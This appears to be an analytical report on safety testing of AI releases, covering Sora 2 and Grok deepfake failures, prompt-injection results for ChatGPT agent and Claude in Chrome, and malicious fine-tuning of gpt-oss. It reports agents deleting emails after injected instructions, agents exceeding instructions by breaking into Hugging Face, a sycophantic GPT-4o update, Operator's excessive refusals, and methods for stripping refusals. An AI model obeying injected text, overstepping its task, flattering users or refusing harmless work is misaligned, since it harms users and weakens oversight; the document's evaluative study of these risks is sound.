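The filters did better on sexual content when it involved a real person's likeness, where a mistake does the most damage, but they still missed 16 in every 1,000 such videos. These figures cover only the check on finished videos. The prompt filters probably stopped some attempts earlier, but a determined user can keep trying after a refusal.

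OpenAI published no score for Sora 2's central promise, that it would not depict people without their consent. The likeness score covers only sexual content. A video of an actor eating breakfast, made without the actor's consent, would break the promise but pass a nudity filter. OpenAI had published a test of this kind for public figures in DALL·E 3, and soon after Sora 2's release users found the weakness that such a test is meant to detect.

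### Bryan Cranston and Martin Luther King

Sora was popular at first, with more than a million downloads in about ten days, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Discontinuing Sora AI Video App* (2026). While the app was still invitation-only, some users generated the face and voice of the actor Bryan Cranston, who had not opted in. Cranston complained to SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union. OpenAI then agreed to work with the union and talent agencies on better protections, as TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails* reports. The company expressed regret and said it had strengthened its safeguards, according to Investing.com's *Bryan Cranston, SAG-AFTRA and OpenAI address AI likeness issue in Sora 2* (2025).

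Limiting access by invitation helped because the problem surfaced while fewer people could use the app. However, OpenAI learned of it from a famous man backed by a union. A private person whose likeness appeared in someone else's video might never have found out, because Sora showed people only the videos of them that were made with their own cameos.

Users also made videos of dead people, including some of Martin Luther King Jr. that OpenAI itself called disrespectful and that his daughter Bernice King objected to. Fortune (2025) reported on 17 October that OpenAI had paused depictions of King and was strengthening its safeguards for historical figures. OpenAI saw a free speech interest in depicting such people but allowed their estates to opt out, whereas living people had to opt in. There are good reasons for this difference, since historians and satirists need to be able to portray the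 dead. But dead people cannot create cameos, so OpenAI could have seen before launch that it needed a rule for them, and the system card does not mention one.

### The end of Sora

On 23 March 2026, OpenAI relaxed the limit on uploads. *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) explains that users could now turn photos of friends and relatives into videos after declaring that everyone shown had consented. OpenAI applied stricter filters to these videos than to those made with cameos, and even stricter ones if the photo showed a child.

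With a cameo, the person depicted gave permission directly, but under the new rule OpenAI relied on the user's word that the person had consented. A man who wants to humiliate his former partner will not hesitate to lie about that. The filters might still stop him from making anything sexual or violent, but they would be less likely to catch a video that only people who know her would recognize as embarrassing.

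This rule was not in place long enough for anyone to judge how well it worked, because OpenAI announced the next day that it was closing Sora. The website and app shut on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gave 24 September 2026 as the closing date for the version that other companies could build on. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) linked the decision to the large amount of computing power Sora used while AI companies were short of it. MacRumors wrote that interest had faded, partly because of the restrictions on celebrities. If so, some of Sora's early popularity depended on videos that OpenAI had promised to prevent.

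OpenAI still offers image editing in ChatGPT, and its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes a model that can change the setting or style of a picture while keeping more of its details. The model builds on the previous version's protections and adds others for new risks. Reusing the protections is reasonable, but earlier test results may no longer hold, because a model that preserves details better can also make a more convincing fake of a real person.

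### Grok's "edit image" button

The button appeared on X just before Christmas 2025 and worked on any image on the platform. Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni, după scandalul „deepfake”-urilor generate de Grok*, a Romanian report based on AFP coverage, describes complaints that people were using it to remove some or all of a person's clothes. According to Privacy International's *Collateral Damage*, the victims included women, celebrities, politicians and reportedly children, and the images were made from ordinary photos that people had posted online. Jaruszewski's *Musks Chatbot Grok verbreitet weiter sexualisierte Deepfakes* reported on 7 January 2026 that Grok was still producing such images.

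The most serious estimate appears in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026), which reports that Grok generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse that then spread on X. The figure comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. It is better treated as a rough estimate than an exact count, partly because deciding whether an image is sexual and shows a child often takes judgement. Even a tenth of that number would be a very serious failure.

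The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their services create. Vergnolle writes that this framework should have helped prevent the scandal. To do so, X's assessment had to consider Grok as well as what users post. An assessment of users' posts alone would cover abusive pictures made elsewhere, but not the risk of X giving users a tool to make such pictures.

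xAI, now called SpaceXAI, has since restricted Grok in the United Kingdom. Users of the separate Grok app there can no longer view, generate or share pornography, and its companion characters may not hold sexually explicit conversations. CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*, a Reuters report of 14 October 2026, describes these changes. They may do little for many of the victims, because a picture that shows a colleague in underwear may not count as pornography. Reuters had also found Grok still making sexualised images of people after users stated that the subjects had not consented. This should be the easiest case to refuse, since the user has already told the system what is wrong with the request. X did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment on the regulator's statement.

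### The investigations in late 2026

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened an investigation into X in January 2026. It has asked how X assessed the risk of illegal content, how easily users could report it, and how X decided what to remove. In an October 2026 update, Ofcom (2026) said it had gathered extensive evidence and would now decide whether X had met its duties. If it finds reasonable grounds to think X failed, it will issue a provisional view, and X can respond before the final decision.

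The investigation has already led X to change its systems, after Ofcom found that some accounts without a verified age could still see pornography on the platform. That change did not concern Grok's image editing. The News' *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* reports that Ofcom will now focus on illegal content and on how X handles reports and complaints.

The European Commission is also investigating X under the DSA. When Vergnolle wrote on 3 December, nearly a year after the complaints began, neither regulator had decided whether X broke the law. Meanwhile, the rules for platforms have become stricter. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images, including deepfakes.

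### What a test before release could have caught

A basic test would have shown that Grok complied with requests to undress people. Testers could have used photos of adult volunteers, asked Grok to remove their clothes, and counted how often it did. They would not have needed an elaborate jailbreak, since users got these images with simple text prompts. OpenAI had tested GPT-4o's image generation on hundreds of requests for erotic content nine months earlier, and had included photo uploads in its automated tests.

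Testing protections for children is harder because testers should not create sexual images of children, even to check a filter. They can still measure whether the system detects a child in an ordinary photo, as OpenAI did, and whether it then blocks every edit. Alternatively, the developer can block all edits to photos of children until it has a better safeguard, which would have been a sensible rule for Grok at launch.

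These tests measure a failure rate, but the number of victims also depends on how many people use the tool. Suppose a filter misses 1.6% of abusive requests, the same share that Sora 2's filters missed for sexual content with a real likeness. It would let through 16 of 1,000 such requests, or 16,000 of a million. Laboratory tests can't show how many requests users will make, but a company that runs a large social network can roughly estimate how many people will see a new button.

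X also made abuse easier in ways that had little to do with how well Grok edited images. With a separate app, a harasser has to save a woman's photo, upload it, make the fake and find somewhere to post it. On X, the photo, the editing tool and the audience were in one place. Her friends and colleagues might see the fake before she did, and other users could copy the idea. Apps for undressing people in photos already existed, so someone who looked only at the model's capabilities might have judged its marginal risk to be small. Most of the added risk came from how easily people could use the tool and how many others would see the results.

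A limited release could have revealed some of this. Before launching DALL·E 3, OpenAI analysed more than 100,000 requests from early users, found about 3,500 images containing public figures, and strengthened its safeguards. xAI could have given the button to a small group and checked how many edits removed clothing. A small trial might still have underestimated the problem, because users who see others getting away with abuse may join in. The harm from the King videos also depended partly on sharing. A filter that checks one clip at a time may allow a silly video of King, even though his daughter finds the collection as a whole demeaning.

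### The EU ban on intimate deepfakes

The EU responded to the Grok case by changing its AI law. Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect* reports that, since 2 December 2026, the law has banned AI systems that generate or alter sexually explicit images so that they appear to show an identifiable real person who has not consented. Nobody may sell such systems, put them into service or use them in the EU, and the ban extends to apps that contain them. The Commission has also asked Google, Apple and Meta how they are protecting users from these tools. Those requests do not mean the companies have broken the law.

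The ban applies to the tool, so regulators can act before someone is harmed and reports a picture. How much the ban would have restricted Grok depends partly on how regulators interpret "sexually explicit". A narrow reading may not cover a picture in which Grok has replaced a woman's coat with a bikini, although she could find it just as degrading as an explicit one.

Enforcement will also be harder away from the large platforms. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members depicted in or associated with sexual deepfakes, including about one in six of the women. That figure includes search results for pages that no longer exist or may never have contained an image. Manipulated images of eight members, all women, were still online, and sites displayed the biographies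 or portraits of 22 members next to a link to an undressing app.

Most of this material is on small sites, often based outside the EU, while the DSA's strictest duties apply only to the largest platforms. The EU also sets no fixed deadline for removing such images, whereas new rules in the United States and the United Kingdom allow 48 hours. Shultz and colleagues want search engines to drop every page of a site that the authorities have seized, and payment companies and web hosts to check who they serve. They also want the ban to cover the misuse of open-weight models, which regulators cannot remove from the computers of everyone who has downloaded them.

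## Acting on a computer: ChatGPT agent

An agent is a model that carries out tasks by clicking, typing, logging in and paying. A user can ignore a chatbot that misunderstands a request and recommends the wrong running shoes, but an agent may buy them before the user can object, unless the developer builds in a pause. Any web page or email an agent opens may also contain a prompt injection, which is text written to make the agent follow an attacker's instructions. If the injection works, the attacker can make the agent misuse whatever it has access to, such as the user's inbox.

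OpenAI released ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025. It combined two products OpenAI had already tested and released separately, one that researched questions on the web and one that operated a browser. OpenAI therefore had to decide whether its findings about each product still applied to the combination.

### Anthropic's early release

Anthropic had released computer use to developers in public beta on 22 October 2024 (*Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku*, 2024). The model looked at screenshots, worked out how many pixels to move the cursor, and clicked. On OSWorld, a test of computer tasks, it scored 14.9%, which was above the 7.7% of the next-best model of its kind but well below the 70–75% that people score. While Anthropic was recording a demonstration, Claude accidentally stopped a screen recording and lost the footage.

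Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* explains why the company released computer use so early. Anthropic saw it mainly as a way for a model to apply skills it already had. The company assessed the model under its own rules and kept it at ASL-2, the level below the one it later applied to Claude Opus 4. It expected future models to carry catastrophic risks and thought computer use might make those risks worse, so it preferred to start dealing with the problems "before the stakes are too high".

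This is a good argument about catastrophic risks, but a stolen password was already serious for its owner. Anthropic knew about prompt injection and told developers to take precautions. The Decoder reported in January 2025 that OpenAI had delayed its own agent, Operator, over the same problem, and that OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba had said Anthropic released its agent without proper safeguards. The low-stakes period was also short, since Anthropic released Opus 4 under the stricter ASL-3 protections later that year, with prompt injection still unsolved.

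### The two products OpenAI combined

Operator, released in January 2025, used a version of GPT-4o to control a browser through screenshots, a cursor and a keyboard. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) applied GPT-4o's risk ratings for persuasion and hacking to Operator without repeating the tests. OpenAI thought that the ability to click might make a difference in the tests of biological tools and autonomous action, so it adapted those tests, and it rated both risks low.

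Operator succeeded at only 1% of the biological tasks, but it often failed because it misread the screen. In one task, it found the page with a virus's genetic sequence in all ten attempts but never copied the letters correctly. As with GPT-4V, the low rating therefore depended partly on a weakness that a better model or a different tool could remove.

In May 2025, OpenAI moved Operator to a model based on o3, its reasoning model at the time. In an addendum to the o3 system card, OpenAI (2025) applied o3's risk levels to the new version because it had little extra training and no direct access to a coding environment or a terminal (a window for running typed commands). OpenAI also confirmed that the new version did worse than o3 on biology tests. As with GPT-Live, a later developer can use the stated conditions to decide when to test again.

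Deep research, released in February 2025, searched the web and wrote long reports with citations. According to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), deep research could not visit or construct arbitrary web addresses, which blocked one way of sending a user's data to an attacker. Its tool for running code had no internet access. After safety training, injected instructions succeeded in at most 0.51% of cases in any text test and 2.63% in any test with images. OpenAI expected some real attacks to be more advanced than those in its tests.

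ChatGPT agent could read web pages, act on websites, run terminal commands, and open a user's files or email through connections to other services. Combining these tools removes two protections, since an agent without private data has little to leak and one that reads nothing from strangers is hard to attack. OpenAI acknowledged in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that prompt injections could do more harm than in earlier products because the agent had more tools available at once.

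### What OpenAI reused and what it tested

OpenAI reused safeguards and test designs from the earlier products, but relatively few findings.

| Area | Taken from earlier work | New for ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Safety training, monitoring, and pauses when the user stops watching | Further injection tests, limits on the terminal's internet access, and memory switched off |
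| Mistakes | Confirmation before consequential actions | Scores for changes to file permissions and for high-stakes messages |
| Harmful tasks | Refusals and blocked websites | Revised rules and a test of privacy-invasive tasks |
| Hacking | Comparison with o3 | Repeated tests on a revised set of challenges |
| Biology | Question sets and comparison with o3 | Tests of the agent by outside experts and novices |

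Operator had inherited o3's hacking rating partly because it had no terminal. ChatGPT agent has one, and OpenAI repeated the hacking tests. With 12 attempts at each of more than 100 challenges, the agent performed about as well as o3. It failed to complete either of two simulated network attacks without being given part of the solution. OpenAI concluded that the agent was below the High level for hacking.

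Web access made some capabilities harder to measure. A model that finds a published solution online may score well without being able to solve the problem itself, so for the hacking challenges OpenAI focused on results obtained without browsing. For biology it often left browsing on, since finding and combining obscure information could itself help an attacker.

### Prompt injection

OpenAI ran several tests on both the new agent and the two versions of Operator. Higher scores are better.

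| What the model should do | ChatGPT agent | Operator, GPT-4o | Operator, o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore irrelevant instructions in the visual browser | 95% | 82% | 89% |
| Resist leaking data already in the conversation | 78% | 75% | 80% |
| Resist fetching private data and then leaking it | 67% | 58% | 75% |
| Ask for confirmation before a consequential action | 91.0% | 90.8% | 92.1% |
| Refuse high-stakes financial tasks | 89% | 92% | 98% |

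The agent was better than either version of Operator at ignoring irrelevant instructions, and it scored 99.5% on a separate test with a text browser. But it did worse than the o3 version of Operator on both tests of data theft. The weakest result, 67%, is the most worrying because the new connections give an attacker more data to fetch. No published score specifically measures resistance to attacks through those connections or the terminal.

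OpenAI chose difficult scenarios and tested the model without the surrounding protections, so these figures do not mean that a third of hostile pages would steal a user's data. Monitors, confirmations and restrictions on the terminal might stop an attack that the model failed to resist. Outside security firms also tested the agent for data theft, but OpenAI withheld the details to avoid helping attackers. Withholding them is reasonable, but OpenAI could have published an overall success rate for attacks with every protection switched on.

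For Operator, OpenAI had at least published results for its separate injection monitor. The monitor caught all but one of 77 attempts and wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, or about 0.3%. During one red-teaming session, OpenAI raised the monitor's detection rate for attacks from 79% to 99% within a day. This shows that quick updates to a monitor are useful, but the monitor had been missing about a fifth of those attacks until testers found them.

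### Mistakes and confirmations

Agents can also cause harm without any attacker. OpenAI gave Operator 100 tasks of the kind it expected from users, with safeguards switched off, and found 13 errors. Users could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five included an email to the wrong person and a reminder to take medicine on the wrong date.

OpenAI's main safeguard was to make the agent ask the user before it finished an action with outside effects, such as buying something or sending an email. On 607 tasks, Operator asked for confirmation 92% of the time when it should have. OpenAI estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%. The two figures are so close that OpenAI appears to have assumed users notice almost every error they are shown, but someone who has approved twenty correct emails may not check the address on the next one.

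ChatGPT agent asked for confirmation in 91% of relevant cases overall. OpenAI said the true rate was higher because many of the recorded failures were errors in the test. The agent asked every time before completing a financial transaction or changing file permissions, and 99.9% of the time before sending a high-stakes message. It is sensible for the rates to be highest for these actions, since an unwanted bank payment matters more than an unwanted calendar entry.

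OpenAI also tested by hand whether the agent would mistakenly share private data, and the agent passed all eight tests. But an agent that failed 31% of the time would still have about a one in 20 chance of passing all eight, if the outcomes were independent. Even a few hundred automated tests would have given a much better estimate of the failure rate.

For sensitive websites, such as email and banking, OpenAI added "watch mode", which pauses the agent when the user becomes inactive or leaves the conversation. This makes it more likely that someone is there to notice a mistake, but it removes much of the benefit of delegating the task.

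### Harmful tasks

Asking the user for confirmation does little to prevent harm when the user wants the harmful result, so OpenAI also trained the agent to refuse some tasks. It refused 98.5% of privacy-invasive tasks and 97% of prohibited financial tasks, such as gambling. It refused 89% of high-stakes financial tasks, such as transferring money between accounts, compared with 98% for the o3 version of Operator.

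OpenAI did not explain why the newer product did worse. It may have been a side effect of training the agent to complete a wider range of tasks. In testing, the agent always asked for confirmation before making a transaction, which should limit accidental transfers, but a user could still approve a transfer that OpenAI had decided the agent should not make.

OpenAI published no matching rate of unnecessary refusals for these tasks. This matters because Operator had been extremely cautious. On OpenAI's standard test for ChatGPT, it accepted only 55% of harmless requests, compared with 90% for GPT-4o.

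The scores also come from the model OpenAI tested in July 2025. AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* later listed GPT-5.1 among the models available in the product and still gave a system card as the product's documentation. The terminal restrictions might work equally well with a new model, but whether the model asks for confirmation has to be tested again.

### Why OpenAI treated the agent as High in biology

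OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Its previous models were already close to the High threshold, and this one was somewhat better. OpenAI reasoned that small improvements like this could add up to push a model past the threshold, so it applied the stronger safeguards.

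On 350 virology questions, the agent did no better than earlier models, though all of them beat the average human score of 40%. On 108 open-ended questions about faulty laboratory procedures, it did better than the other models but worse than the median expert, who scored 42%. SecureBio tested the agent on part of its Virology Capabilities Test and also found no improvement over o3.

The clearest improvement was in finding and combining information. SecureBio chose ten difficult questions that required an extensive search of the scientific literature. ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. The sample is small, and the comparison favours the agent because o3 usually got these questions wrong when SecureBio selected them. But SecureBio's testers found that the agent gave better citations, located information in obscure publications, and could handle several parts of a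 project in one request. They judged that some of these abilities were new and would be particularly useful to someone planning harm.

That finding complicates Anthropic's view that computer use is mainly a way to apply existing skills. The agent may have no more knowledge of biology than o3, but if it can find the relevant papers, a novice doesn't have to know which ones to look for. A test of the model's knowledge wouldn't measure this advantage.

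Seven other experts spent three to five hours each with a version that did not refuse requests. They thought it could save experienced researchers days of work, but that inexperienced users would still need laboratory skills and good judgement. Some of its errors could set a project back by months. It did worse at practical computer tasks than at answering questions, partly because of technical faults.

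OpenAI then tested whether novices could get dangerous help from the agent with its safeguards in place. The novices took an hour-long quiz about anthrax or abrin, a plant toxin, using search engines and other resources, and then took another with the agent available. With the agent, average scores rose from 44.7% to 50.5% for abrin and fell from 37.8% to 36.9% for anthrax. The study found no evidence of a large effect, but it was not designed to detect a small or moderate one.

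OpenAI cited this result as evidence that users were unlikely to assemble dangerous information piece by piece. A one-hour quiz is weak evidence for that, because in OpenAI's own threat model an attacker would probably have to question the system persistently for weeks or months.

OpenAI added stronger safeguards because of the High designation. It trained the model to refuse to help with weapons and to avoid giving detailed help with sensitive biological work. One filter identified conversations about biology and sent them to a second model, which classified the content as dangerous or not. On deliberately difficult examples, the second model caught 83.8% of the dangerous content, and about a third of what it flagged was harmless. The UK AI Security Institute found seven attacks that worked across many requests in early versions of the agent, and OpenAI patched them.

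OpenAI could also ban suspicious accounts. These safeguards depend on OpenAI running the model on its own servers, so its biology tests on gpt-oss, which anyone can download, had to address a different problem. The precaution was a good decision for ChatGPT agent, since definitive evidence might have come only after someone had misused the agent.

### From one hostile page to a hundred

A low failure rate on each page can still leave a high risk over many pages. Suppose an agent obeys the attacker on 1% of the hostile pages it opens. If the outcomes are independent, its chance of resisting the attacks on all 100 of 100 such pages is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one attack succeeds is about 63%.

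The assumption of independence may be wrong. If one attacker puts the same text on all 100 pages, an agent that resists it once will probably resist it again. If the agent responds the same way every time, the chance of at least one success stays at 1%. If the pages contain 100 different attacks and exactly one works, the average success rate is also 1%, but an agent that opens every page is certain to fail. An attacker who learns from each failure may do better than the simple calculation predicts.

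Prompt injections succeed more often when attackers can try repeatedly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from Gray Swan, a security firm, in which very strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been about 38% with ten and 99% with 100, so Opus 4.5 was probably resistant to some attacks however often the testers tried.

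Across many users, the expected number of successful attacks is the same whether or not the attacks succeed independently of one another. Independence affects only how far the actual number may vary from that average.

### Anthropic's browser extension

In August 2025, Anthropic gave 1,000 subscribers an extension that let Claude act in their Chrome browsers. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* reports tests of 123 cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time before the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. In one case, Claude had deleted a user's emails after following instructions in a malicious message. On four kinds of attack specific to browsers, the new safeguards reduced the success rate from 35.7% to zero.

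Anthropic ran these tests in an experimental mode where Claude acted without most of the usual confirmations. By default, Claude asked before risky actions such as buying something or sharing personal data, so attacks may have succeeded less often in ordinary use. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, still called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that it was wise to release such a tool without completely reliable protection. A limited trial can teach a developer about attacks it had not imagined, but his criticism is hard to dismiss when an agent can read someone's private email.

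In November 2025, Anthropic opened the extension to all subscribers on its Max plan and reported that attacks succeeded 1.4% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards. This figure cannot be compared directly with August's 11.2% because it came from a new test, in which an automated attacker had 100 attempts in each environment and could adapt its methods. Results for several models on the new test allow a fairer comparison. With the safeguards from the original launch, attacks succeeded 10.7% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.6% against Opus 4.5. The improved safeguards reduced those rates to 2.0% and 1.4%, so most of the improvement came from the safeguards rather than the newer model.

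### The results in 2026

Anthropic's later tests also show that the result depends heavily on what the agent is doing, so a developer can't assume that a finding about a coding tool applies to computer use. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempted attacks failed in a restricted coding environment. Against an agent that operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

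By August 2026, none of the attacks in Anthropic's original browser test worked against several of the latest models, even without additional safeguards, so Anthropic retired the test and used stronger attacks from professional red teamers. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* gives the results. Each row below compares the same model or product on one test.

| Test | Model or product | Before added safeguards | With added safeguards |
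|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025, 123 cases | Claude for Chrome | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| February 2026, 200 attempts on a computer | Opus 4.6 | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| August 2026, stronger browser attacks | Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | 16.7% |
| August 2026, stronger browser attacks | Opus 5 | 3.8% | 0% |

The two August 2026 rows are comparable because they come from the same test, although Opus 5 had newer safeguards. The other rows come from different tests, so their percentages don't form a trend. Anthropic also changed the grading software and let the models reason before acting, which affects comparisons with November 2025 even on the old test.

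In November 2025, Anthropic reported an attack success rate of 1.4% for Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards. On the harder test, with the best safeguards available that November, the rate was 16.7%. The rate was higher because the attackers had become better, or at least because Anthropic had started testing with better ones, not because the model had become worse. A published rate therefore describes resistance to a particular collection of attacks, and even a rate of zero may not last.

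Opus 5 is nevertheless a substantial improvement. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks failed in all 129 browser scenarios in the model's system card. On a more general test by Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The article's headline overstates the result, since some attacks in the general test still succeeded. OpenAI had acknowledged the previous December that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

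In September 2026, OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust" to prompt injections than GPT-5.6 Sol. There is no shared test, so this does not show whether Astra is safer than Opus 5. Agents have also become more useful, which makes people more likely to give them access to important accounts. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a different test from the one on which Claude scored 14.9% in 2024.

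As the models improved, Anthropic reduced the number of decisions it asked users to make. In November 2025, it let users approve a whole plan before Claude carried it out. By the general release in August 2026, a classifier could approve each action by checking that it was safe and matched the request, though users could still approve actions themselves. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* instead recommends mandatory human approval for payments, data exports and destructive actions.

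Automatic approval may work better than asking a tired user to approve fifty actions one by one. But it also makes the classifier's mistakes matter more, because a person may not see the action before it happens. Anthropic's attack tests measure whether an outsider can redirect Claude, but not how often an agent exceeds its instructions without an attacker, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

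## Open weights: gpt-oss

On 5 August 2025, less than three weeks after releasing ChatGPT agent, OpenAI published the weights of two reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI changed how it released the models but added no modality, since both work only with text. Anyone can download and retrain them, and the smaller one runs on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory.

OpenAI had relied on filters, monitoring and account bans for ChatGPT agent, but none of these work on a copy of a model that someone else runs. It therefore had to find out what gpt-oss could do after an attacker had retrained it, so it did the retraining itself. The resulting study is good evidence of what such an attacker could have achieved in August 2025, but it is less convincing as a guide to which models a developer should release.

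### What a download changes

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts the release of gpt-oss with an update that OpenAI was able to withdraw. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI could not withdraw gpt-oss-120b in the same way. People were downloading it from Hugging Face more than three million times a month, and existing copies would keep working even if OpenAI took down its page.

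A determined attacker will also use a modified version of the model rather than the published one. Further training can remove a model's refusals, and people have already made thousands of open text models with their safeguards disabled. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that one professional team can strip a model's safeguards and republish it for users who lack the skill to do this themselves. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, produced the framework jointly. It also notes that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals by accident. A shop that trains a model on its customer emails could do this without noticing.

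OpenAI called its safety document a model card rather than a system card because other companies would build the systems. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) leaves those companies several problems to handle, much as Meta did with Llama 3.2. Developers should not show users the model's written reasoning without filtering it, because OpenAI deliberately did not train that reasoning to follow its content rules. They also can't rely on their instructions to the model as much as they could with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar ability. On a test of how well models resist users' attempts to override such instructions, gpt-oss-120b scored 0.780 and o4-mini 0.917.

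The card reports that gpt-oss-120b gave safe answers to at least 97.9% of requests containing a known jailbreak. In Cisco's later tests, attacks on the model succeeded 7.24% of the time with a single prompt and 61.22% of the time when the attacker could continue the conversation. Cisco sells protection against such attacks and tested the model without the filters a careful business would add. Even so, the single-prompt score does not measure how a customer service chatbot built on gpt-oss will behave over twenty messages.

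### The attacker OpenAI assumed

OpenAI first tested gpt-oss-120b as published and found it below the High level in biology and chemistry, in hacking, and in AI self-improvement. It then asked whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach High in the first two areas. It left out self-improvement because the model was far from High there and a little more training was unlikely to change that.

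*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who understands machine learning, has good training software, can collect specialist data, and can spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing. The attacker cannot train a model as capable as gpt-oss from scratch. That limit makes sense, since anyone who could build such a model would gain little from downloading one.

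OpenAI carried out two kinds of malicious fine-tuning. In the first, it removed the model's refusals. In the second, it also tried to make the model as capable as possible in a dangerous field. For biology, it trained the model on specialist material and improved its use of a web browser; for hacking, it trained the model on practice challenges. OpenAI used its own best training methods, described them only in general terms, and did not release the retrained models.

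Wallace and colleagues compared the results with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's closed model o3. In biology, they used a version of o3 that did not refuse, to approximate what an attacker could get out of a closed model by jailbreaking it or splitting up a harmful request.

The comparison with o3 also tied the results to OpenAI's risk levels. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High, so a weaker model should be below High too. But the margin below High may be thin. Weeks earlier, OpenAI had treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology, partly because the company's earlier models were already close to the threshold.

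### What the retrained models could do

Removing the refusals worked almost completely. The refusal rate fell to near zero on unsafe prompts, and the model kept its general abilities.

One biology test consists of long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The published gpt-oss scored 0% because it refused to answer. After retraining, it scored higher than human experts, who got roughly 20%. A developer that tested only the published version would not have learned how much the model knows about the subject.

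| Test | Retrained gpt-oss and o3 | Retrained gpt-oss and open models |
|---|---|---|
| Hands-on biological knowledge | gpt-oss one point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Questions on creating a biological threat | o3 higher | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | o3 higher | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | o3 higher | Clearly above all three |
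| Four outside biology tests, run with SecureBio | About equal on average | About 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with browsing |
| Professional hacking challenges | o3 three points higher | Not compared |
| Attacks on five simulated networks | Neither completed any without help | Not compared |

The retrained model fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even though OpenAI had trained it specifically for this. OpenAI also noted that a text-only model is of limited use in visual laboratory work. Every question with an image had to be left out of SecureBio's virology test.

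The text-only limit is less secure for a downloadable model than for a closed one. Someone with the gpt-oss weights could try to attach an image encoder, as Meta did with Llama 3.1. A simpler method would be to use another model to describe a photograph in words. OpenAI's tests therefore cover gpt-oss as a text model, and the finding would need to be reassessed if someone published a version that could process images.

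Hacking skill barely improved. The published model had never refused a request in the hacking tests, so removing refusals made no difference there, and web browsing rarely helped. Most failures weren't specific to hacking: the model wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools, or gave up on a promising approach too early.

An attacker could compensate by trying many times. Wallace and colleagues estimated how far this would go with the formula

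pass@k = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)),

where pass@k is the percentage of challenges solved within k attempts, p is the chance of success on one attempt, and α describes how much the attempts resemble each other. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. If α is smaller, later attempts tend to repeat earlier failures, so each one adds less. Fitting this to their results, they estimated that the model would need about 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. Someone searching public code for flaws on a private computer could afford that. Someone attacking a company's live network would probably be noticed first.

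OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the retrained gpt-oss-120b had not reached High in either area.

### METR's review

Before the release, OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, made 17 of the 22. OpenAI counts nine of METR's recommendations as adopted, while METR's table adds up to eight. The difference may be one recommendation that METR regards as only partly addressed.

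OpenAI limited the review to changes it could make within 14 business days, and METR did not consider whether OpenAI should release the weights. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. METR removed one reference at OpenAI's request but says its conclusions did not change.

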